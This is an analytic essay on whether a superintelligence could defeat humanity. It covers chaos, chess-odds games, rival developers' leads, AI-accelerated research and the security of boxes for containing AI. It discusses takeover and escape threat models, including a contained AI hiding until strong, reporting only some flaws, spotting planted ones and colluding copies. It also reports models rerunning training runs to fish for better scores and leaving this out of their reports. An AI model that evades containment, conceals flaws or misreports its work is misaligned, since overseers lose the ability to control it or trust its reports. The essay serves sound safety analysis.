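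AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that if people were already close to the best possible performance on many skills, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, they might not be at much of a disadvantage against a superintelligence. For example, suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out, and a good human forecaster puts it at 65%. On expected squared error, a common score for forecasts where lower is better, the human gets 0.2125 and a perfect forecaster gets 0.21, so perfect forecasting would add little.

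It is hard to know where the ceiling is. "Everything that anyone could find out" covers a lot, and an AI that had read every voter's messages would know things no pollster does. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* mocks the general attitude through a chess player who says that the most important lessons come first, so nobody could be much better than he is.

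The clearest ceilings come from chaos, where small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. If the error starts at $e_0$ and doubles every $T$ days, it reaches a useless size $E$ after

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Measurements a thousand times better divide $e_0$ by a thousand, which adds about ten doublings. If errors double every two days, that is 20 more days of useful forecast. Measurements a million times better add only 40. Weather is probably even less forgiving, because the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement would buy less time than the one before.

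*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) puts the usual limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces this figure to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days. The researchers tried to beat the limit by using machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of past forecasts, and got useful accuracy for at least 33 days. Because they worked backwards from weather that had already happened, they showed that good enough starting conditions exist, but a forecaster would have to find them in advance. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) asks whether AI weather models have a realistic butterfly effect. This matters because a model in which small errors died away would look more predictable than the real atmosphere.

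Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, gives a simpler example. In pinball, the uncertainty about where the ball is grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. By the same arithmetic, a player who could aim a thousand times more precisely could predict the ball's path for about four more bounces. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply this limit on prediction to any mind that obeys the laws of physics, however much computing power it has.

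*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but denies that they would stop an AI from taking over. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a good planner chooses plans that don't depend on unpredictable facts. Pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper and aim again instead of calculating its path 12 bounces ahead. Similarly, an AI that wanted to steal money wouldn't need to know next month's weather.

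That seems a good answer to anyone who thinks chaos would make a superintelligence harmless. It is a weaker answer if the AI has to stay hidden, because correcting a plan takes time, and a surprise such as an early visit from an auditor could expose the AI before it could adjust. Chaos is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that an AI could foresee every move from the beginning than to doubt that it could succeed by improvising.

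### Chess with missing pieces

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher whom MIRI quotes, asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will make better moves than humans. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI that had just escaped would own almost nothing. When chess players of very different strength want an interesting game, the stronger one gives "odds" by starting with a piece missing. These games show how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

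In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested whether he could beat Stockfish 14, one of the best chess programs, if it started with fewer pieces. Chess players measure skill in Elo points, and someone rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%. Titotal is rated about 1,100 and Stockfish 14 about 3,549, which gives him an estimated one in 1.3 million chance of winning an even game. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When it started without a rook, he lost some 20 games in a row before he drew one, and needed about 30 more before he won.

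He swapped pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. At queen odds, he began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. People fighting a rogue AI might do something similar by disconnecting networks and going back to simpler machines, leaving it fewer places to surprise them.

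Stockfish is a poor test of what intelligence can do from a disadvantage, though, because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, and does little to trick a weak one. The volunteers behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, have trained versions for handicap games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they had the network practise against a program that imitated strong human players. These versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated until the person makes a mistake. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on them, reported their matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

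| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz, 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
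| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Blitz, 3 minutes each plus 1 second a move | Leela lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet, which is faster than blitz | Drawn match |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize that only Xiong won, although grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster) played more than 400 games at that speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates from the slow games that a human rated about 2,400 would have a fair match at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds. If an ordinary top program is rated around 3,550, a rook makes up for about 1,150 rating points and a knight for about 950, though these figures are rough because programs and people seldom play each other on equal terms. For larger handicaps, Leela Chess Zero's *The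 Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimates that each further point of material is worth about 70 Elo points, enough to raise the weaker player's expected score from 50% to 60%.

Time to think also mattered a lot. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was about 2,909 in blitz against top grandmasters but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both, so the extra time helped only the people. It made a difference of nearly 600 points, about half as much as the rook. If this carries over at all, it supports the view that the speed of a takeoff matters a great deal, because a rogue AI would be much more dangerous to people who had to respond within hours than to people who had months.

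The advantage that a handicap gives the human has also shrunk. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* estimated that AlphaZero, a program from 2017, would play at a rating of about 1,500 without its queen and lose easily to a grandmaster. By the end of 2025, a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. Anyone who had treated a missing queen as a safe margin would have been wrong within a few years, mainly because programmers had begun to work on that particular problem. Casual games may exaggerate the change, since *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or take a harder challenge, while people who lose keep trying. This may not apply to the Jerusalem players, who were competing for money.

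Nobody knows what advantage in real-world resources, such as data centres, would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess. Some differences between chess and a real conflict favour the AI, which might be able to act out of its opponents' sight, invent new technology and persuade people to change sides. Titotal accepts this, but thinks the imbalance of resources might be enormous, with all the world's armies against an AI that still needed people to supply its electricity. He adds that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm. People would also benefit from the AI's lack of practice. The versions of the chess engine Leela that play at odds had played over a million public games by December 2025, whereas an AI might get only one attempt at a takeover.

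A commenter on titotal's post objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. This is the most important difference from chess, where both players know when the game has begun. People's initial advantage, represented by the extra queen, helps only if they discover the AI while they still have that advantage, so the chess results cannot show whether they would act in time.

### Can anyone test "it would find a way"?

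Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, though nobody can say how. They point out that it is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, but practically impossible to predict where each molecule will go. MIRI likewise thinks that nobody today can predict the specifics of what a superintelligence would do, but expects it to win. One name for this situation is Vingean uncertainty. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* gives the example of a chess game against Stockfish, which you will almost certainly lose, though you don't know which moves will beat you.

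The reasoning is sound when there is independent evidence about the outcome. We can be sure about Stockfish because it has a record of games against opponents of known strength, and about the ice cube because we understand heat. Ceglowski recalls that in 1945 physicists had to work out whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. No superintelligence has a record against humanity, and nobody knows of comparable laws governing how intelligence turns into power.

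MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. If it had 20 independent plans, each with a 10% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one worked. But the plans would not be independent, because one failed attempt could alert people to the rest, and a single mistaken belief about how people behave might ruin all 20.

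No result could refute the usual claim that a superintelligence "would find a way." If an AI fails to escape, a believer can always answer that it was not intelligent enough. If "superintelligence" means whatever is intelligent enough to find a way, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any machine that people might build. To make the claim testable, its proponents would have to specify a particular system, a set of safeguards and a time limit. For example, they could predict that a particular model, starting with one stolen password, will take over a particular network within a week in at least half of its attempts.

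Researchers could then vary the AI's head start, as the chess players do. They might give it no password, then one, then a human helper, and see how much help it needed to beat the same defenders. If each new generation of AI needed almost as large a head start as the last, that would support Davis's view of intelligence and power, but a head start that kept shrinking towards nothing would support Bostrom's. Researchers can test skills such as breaking into computers and persuading people separately in this way, and a takeover that depended on several skills would fail if the AI lacked any one of them.

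Nobody can safely test a whole takeover, so researchers would always have to extrapolate from narrower tests. An AI that knew it was being tested might also deliberately do badly, but it could not fake an ability it lacked. Repeated successes would therefore be stronger evidence than repeated failures, unless the researchers had another way to tell that the AI was really trying.

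## The view that no single system would get so far ahead

Bostrom's argument works only if a superintelligence is far ahead of other machines as well as people. The AI in his takeover scenario has no equals, so nobody trying to stop it has a similar AI to help them. If an AI escaped from one company while three others had systems nearly as good, it might do a lot of damage, but it would be hiding from machines about as clever as itself and couldn't count on outplanning them.

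In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive lead over the others. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists the factors he thinks matter. In his historical examples, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. How much a lead like that would matter depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff. It also depends on how quickly ideas spread, whether a government takes over the leading project, and whether staying ahead gets easier once a project is far enough in front.

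### What a six-month lead is worth

Bostrom's ratio for the speed of a takeoff divides optimization power by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence $I$. If recalcitrance stays constant,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI, \qquad I(t) = I_0 e^{kt}$$

where $I_0$ is the intelligence it starts with and $k$ is a constant. This is exponential growth, like compound interest. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$, the equation gains another factor of $I$:

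$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - kI_0t}$$

Intelligence then becomes infinite at $t = 1/(kI_0)$. A real machine would reach some physical limit first, but the equation describes growth that looks gentle for a long time and then turns extremely abrupt. Bostrom's own illustration behaves the same way, and its equation reaches infinity 18 months after the machine's contribution equals that of outsiders.

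Now suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. Under exponential growth, the leader stays ahead by a fixed factor. Under runaway growth, the leader's advantage depends only on $r$, the number of months left before the leader's equation reaches infinity:

$$\frac{I_{\text{leader}}}{I_{\text{rival}}} = 1 + \frac{6}{r}$$

| How intelligence grows | Leader's intelligence compared with that of a rival six months behind |
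|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | 1.26 times, permanently |
| Doubles every month | 64 times, permanently |
| Runaway growth, one year before the end | 1.5 times |
| Runaway growth, one month before the end | 7 times |
| Runaway growth, one day before the end | About 180 times |

So Bostrom's argument doesn't require a long lead, only that growth becomes steep enough before the rival catches up. But the rival will reach the same eventual limit six months after the leader does, and the advantage will disappear unless the leader has used those months to hold the rival back as well as to improve itself.

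The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. A reader of Grace's summary asked why a rival that could see the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, or that the code might not suit its computers. Those delays would matter if growth was very steep, but otherwise probably not much. Grace adds that as long as outsiders do most of the work of improving the leading system, the rest of the world is probably improving at a similar rate.

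*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), which opens a five-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the quantity $I$ exists. It finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most of what a human mind can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. The growth equations rely on the second meaning. But Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be good at designing AI because designing AI is one of the many things human minds can do. If those abilities are separate, a machine might have to improve each of them, in the right balance, before it got any better at AI research.

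A commenter called the single scale a "red herring", because a machine could improve several abilities at once. That seems right, but the ability that improves most slowly could then limit the machine's overall progress. A machine that wrote perfect code but had poor judgement about which experiments to run would soon be held back by a lack of good ideas.

### Why progress might stay spread out

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI to improve much as economies do, through many small innovations that firms copy or buy from one another. He debated this with Yudkowsky, who thought a few deep insights might be enough for one project to get far ahead. Grace quotes Hanson as saying of his nine years as an AI researcher, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference". In his experience, getting many details right mattered more, and no single team gets them all right first.

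The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an awkward case for Hanson because it did make a huge difference. But its inventors at Google published it in 2017, and within a few years every leading developer was using it. So Hanson may have been wrong about how much one idea can matter but still right that good ideas spread to other developers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's summary, makes a similar argument about technology in general. New technologies usually spread, and a small group with a better method usually earns more by selling it than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same estimate, a company that spent $100 billion would have to become only about 100 times as productive,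 so this objection weakens as AI projects grow.

One reader objected that an AI could steal what it needed, or aim to beat only the world's armies and ignore the rest of the economy. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else. But he accepted that a very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For example, if AI research suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anyone had realised, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%.

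Everyone else might not unite against the leader, either. Another reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish. Years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a good reason not to treat "the rest of the world" as a single opponent, though the AI's allies would have their own AIs, which could warn them that Cortés's allies came under Spanish rule themselves.

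Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that the leading system would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future in which people get superhuman results from a large collection of AI services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating, designing engines or writing software, with limited time and resources. Such services could also do AI research, so AI could still speed up its own development, but the improvement would be spread across many systems and organisations. A service that designs engines doesn't need long-term plans, so it has little reason to resist being switched off.

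Drexler accepts that people could still build dangerous agents, but he thinks a world that already had superhuman services for security and planning could cope with them. However, customers may prefer one system that can run a whole project to a hundred services they have to coordinate themselves. By 2026, developers were selling general-purpose models that could design graphics, write software and run experiments, which Drexler's account would not suggest. But people mostly use these models as he expected: they give a copy a job and a budget, and stop it when the job ends.

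The philosopher Nicholas Agar also expects many AIs, and thinks the control problem will probably be solved as AI develops. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) accepts that we could do little about a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate us, but denies that progress in AI is likely to produce such a superintelligence. He argues that we can reasonably expect to solve the problem of controlling AI, as we could expect to build a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres. Nobody could build one in 2016, but battery makers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. He contrasts this with bringing back a live *Tyrannosaurus* by time travel, which no existing technology leads towards.

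Agar's reason is that machines will learn to act in the world gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't have planned a trip there. Agar calls such a system a clumsy agent. If a clumsy AI for cancer research formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody would notice and reprogram it. By the time AIs became skilful, people would have corrected many faults like this, and there would be a community of AIs to restrain any that went wrong, as human communities restrain dangerous people.

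The comparison with batteries is less reassuring than it looks, because anyone can find out how far a car goes by driving it, whereas an AI capable of a treacherous turn could hide the fault its makers were looking for. Agar also imagines programmers rewriting "any offending lines of code", but a neural network's goals are not written in lines of code that a programmer can find and edit. He is right that a long stage in which AI is still clumsy would help a great deal, but his optimism depends on there being one, and that depends on the speed of the takeoff.

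### Many copies instead of one mind

Even if the critics are right that no single AI will far surpass the rest, people might still lose control to AIs no cleverer than humans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that this could happen because there would be so many of them.

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Google, and equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the ones they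 had.

Karnofsky then supposes, for the sake of argument, that these AIs all want to overthrow humanity and would work together. They could behave well for years while companies put them in charge of more and more. Humans could greatly reduce their numbers by shutting down a few large data centres, so the AIs would need places of their own. They might get human allies to rent property and servers, or use a company's servers for their own purposes while appearing to do its work. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars have them too, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly.

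The number of copies that could run depends heavily on how much computing power each one uses. Newer models often work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If that made each copy use a hundred times as much computing power, the number would fall from several hundred million to several million. That would still be far more skilled workers than any company employs, but it would no longer be comparable to the human population.

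It matters more whether the AIs would cooperate with one another. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will keep any one of them in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours, because the outcome would then depend on the strength of all the AIs against all the people. But Grace notes that the copies of an AI could together be more capable than all of humanity and still give it no strategic advantage, because different owners would be using them for different purposes. Copies of one model might well act together, but it is much less clear why one company's AIs would side with another's against the people they both work for. They could have similar faults if their makers trained them in similar ways, but that wouldn't necessarily make them trust each other.

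### How close the rivals are

In late 2026, the leading developers were very close in capability. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, tested models on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average. The next versions held the top two places on Epoch's index of overall capability when Hong (2026) tested them for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but neither did the work to the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

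The lead has also changed hands. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's record on Epoch's index separately. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and for a while it was clearly ahead. Anthropic sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and caught up. This is much what Hanson would have predicted, since a major innovation gave one company a lead for only about a year.

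All of this counts against Bostrom's picture of one system with no equals, but less than it seems to. If growth is runaway, a developer three months ahead has a system only 1.25 times as intelligent as its rival's a year before the end, and ten times as intelligent ten days before it. We would therefore see close competitors most of the time on either view. Epoch also tested only publicly available models, and a company might have a much larger lead with models it has not released.

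### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Runaway growth requires AIs that can do AI research, and Epoch AI tested two models' ability to do so in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

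Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model) but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still failed to match it, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

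So far, these results are evidence against runaway self-improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most tests cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. The misleading reports somewhat support Agar, because the deception was clumsy and the researchers caught it. They also slightly support Karnofsky, because models from two competing companies cheated in the same way. But Owen and Bye tested only one research problem, and they say progress has been exceptionally fast.

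AIs could speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated this at Anthropic and reported in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, points out in a personal commentary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

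This is the best evidence so far for the feedback that Bostrom described, but the cause of the acceleration is disputed. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic merely benefited from the new reasoning methods later than OpenAI did. If AI assistance had added a second speedup on top of those methods, one might expect the fastest developer to be moving at four times the original trend. Instead, each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two.

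Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI's help matters. He takes the report as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires better AI to provide more research labour, that labour to speed up research even if the supply of computers stays the same, and the research to produce better AI. The twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power has not stopped this loop yet, but Davidson thinks it still could. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power has clearly risen, but nobody knows how recalcitrance will change.

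A second set of data looks more dramatic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between) fell 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

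Taken at face value, this points towards a fast takeoff, but there is a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, a model almost three years older, but little better at prediction. The earlier trend was therefore unusually flat, and almost any recovery would look steep beside it. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI took the measurements.

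The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. METR noted in December that two broader measures of capability show no matching break in the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology news site Techkoll. So the sevenfold figure is weak evidence about how fast AI as a whole is improving, and METR's twofold estimate is a better guide.

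A twofold speed-up is compatible with either kind of growth, but whether another follows soon would help distinguish them. In the runaway equation, the proportional growth rate is $1/r$, so it doubles each time the remaining time $r$ halves. Suppose, very roughly, that Epoch's index measures the logarithm of $I$, and that the rate doubled steadily over the 13 months to November 2026. There would then be 13 months left, and the rate would double again by about June 2027. If Anthropic had instead made a single jump by adopting better training methods, its progress in June 2027 would be about as fast as in November 2026.

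## Would a much smarter system defeat any computer security?

Bostrom lists hacking among the superpowers an AI could have, and defines it as being much better at breaking into computers than experts are at protecting them. This definition leaves open whether any amount of intelligence would give an AI that advantage over a carefully built box. Computer security might be like chess, in which a much better player nearly always wins, or like noughts and crosses, in which a careful child can draw with anyone.

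### The case for the attacker

A computer's defenders have to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one, and there are usually many. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most of the world's servers run. The kernel's developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, although programmers had been reading the code since 1991.

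A rough model shows how hard it is to find enough of them. Suppose the software around a contained AI has 50 flaws, any of which would let it out. Its makers search first and find each flaw with a probability of 90%. The AI then has a 50% chance of finding each flaw they missed. The chance that it finds at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.5)^{50} \approx 0.92$$

| Flaws at the start | Share that the makers find first | Chance that the AI gets out |
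|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 99% | 22% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5% |

So makers who find nearly every flaw can still fail to contain the system. Building the box from simpler software with a tenth as many flaws helps them as much as missing only a tenth as many flaws in the original software.

The model assumes that a flaw the makers missed is no harder for the AI to find than any other. That is too pessimistic if both sides search with equally good AIs, because the AI in the box would tend to miss the same flaws. A much smarter AI in the box, though, might find kinds of flaw that nobody had thought to look for, which would make the assumption too optimistic. Human researchers have found such flaws. In January 2018, several teams revealed that a trick processors use to save time could let one program read another's secret data. Most fast processors of the previous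 two decades had some form of the weakness, and even a program with no errors could leak its secrets. Since people overlooked this for 20 years, it would be rash to assume that nothing similar remains.

### The case for the defender

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and a flaw they have repaired properly is gone. Horne also said that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". In a two-week exercise, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used several leading models to search a test version of their research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including an error in the cloud settings that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

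People who build a box for an AI also have advantages that a company defending its network lacks. They can search for security flaws before the AI starts, remove any program the box doesn't need, and watch everything that goes in or out.

Still, finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more. Chismon cites a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. A hospital that learns of a flaw may have to wait to fix it until somebody agrees to take the patient records offline. An AI laboratory should find this easier, since nobody dies if it closes a test environment for a day, but it still has to stop work it wants to finish.

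A laboratory trying to contain its best AI can search for security flaws with an older model, which may be too weak, or ask the contained AI itself. An AI that wanted to get out could report only some of the flaws it found. Its makers could easily confirm that those flaws were real, but not that the list was complete. They might plant a few flaws to test whether the AI reported them, though a clever AI might recognise which ones were planted. So the argument that both sides have the same AI works well for ordinary companies facing ordinary criminals, but less well for the case that worries Bostrom.

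### What a proof about software assumes

Programmers can prove mathematically that some programs have no flaws of certain kinds, rather than hunting for flaws one at a time. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia did this for seL4, a small kernel that mainly keeps the programs on a computer isolated from one another. They wrote a specification, an exact description of everything the kernel may do, and then proved that the kernel's code never does anything else. A computer checked each step of the proof, which was about 200,000 lines long, compared with about 8,700 for the code.

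DARPA, the US military's research agency, later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter. In 2015 it gave professional hackers six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with control of a less important part of the onboard computer, such as the part that handled the camera. They failed to reach the flight controls from there. Their position was fairly similar to that of a contained AI, which also starts inside the system.

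No amount of intelligence makes a proved theorem false, so an AI behind such a kernel would have to look for a mistake in what the proof takes for granted:

- **The specification describes what people want.** If it allows a program to send messages to a printer, the proof covers those messages too, even if the printer has a wireless connection that everyone forgot.
- **The hardware works as its manual describes.** The processor weakness of 2018 broke this assumption.
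- **Everything outside the proof is harmless.** The original seL4 proof took for granted the code that starts the computer and the program that translates the kernel into machine instructions. Later work removed the need to trust the translator on some processors.
- **People set the system up as the proof requires.** A perfect kernel gives no protection if an engineer gives the wrong program permission to use the network.

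All of these can fail, but together they leave much less to check than the tens of millions of lines in Linux. Until recently, the main reason people rarely wrote such proofs was the amount of work involved. The one for seL4 took experts years. AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, so the work should shrink, though people still have to get the specification right.

Encryption depends on a different kind of assumption, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Designers usually prove that breaking a system would require solving one of these problems, but nobody has proved that the problems are hard, and a superintelligence might find an easy way to solve them.

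People have already made discoveries of this kind. SIKE, an encryption system meant to withstand quantum computers, relied on a problem that cryptographers had studied since 2011. In July 2022 NIST, the US agency that sets encryption standards, advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core.

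Apparent breakthroughs can also turn out to be wrong. In April 2024 Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for solving some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Newer encryption standards rely on the difficulty of such problems, so the result alarmed many cryptographers. About eight days later, other researchers found a flaw in the algorithm that Chen could not repair.

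The breaking of SIKE gives Bostrom's argument some support, because the mathematics protecting it had withstood 11 years of study before someone found a new way to attack it. But a contained AI seldom needs to break encryption. It can gain more by finding a password that someone left unprotected, and it cannot use a quantum algorithm without a large quantum computer.

### A missing connection

Security engineers call the absence of any network connection an air gap. An air gap prevents ordinary hacking, however intelligent the AI is, because the AI has no connection through which to send data or commands.

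People sometimes carry things across air gaps, though. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on a removable drive. Skilled people on the outside designed Stuxnet to get in, whereas a contained AI would have to get something out and would then need a careless or willing person to plug it in or act on it. The AI might also use signals its hardware wasn't designed to send, such as Bostrom's radio waves, but these would still need a receiver.

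The main drawback of isolation is inconvenience. Developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips that have to exchange data constantly, so they would have to isolate a whole data centre. Their models also learn to write software by using other people's software, which normally comes from the internet. A laboratory can copy what it needs in advance, but whenever a program is missing, somebody will be tempted to open a connection just for that one.

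### Three barriers and one mistake

Engineers usually respond to such doubts by adding layers. As with Armstrong's precautions for oracles, layers help much less if one cause can defeat them all, and that cause can be an ordinary human mistake as well as a very clever AI. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, perhaps a locked-down virtual machine, a filter on network traffic and a monitor that stops suspicious activity. Each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

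$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or once in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of one mistake that disables all three. For example, the same administrator's password might control the virtual machine, the filter and the monitor. The probability that everything fails becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.010001$$

which is about 1%. Halving the chance of the shared mistake would halve the whole risk. The laboratory should therefore spend its next month giving the barriers separate passwords, separate software and separate staff.

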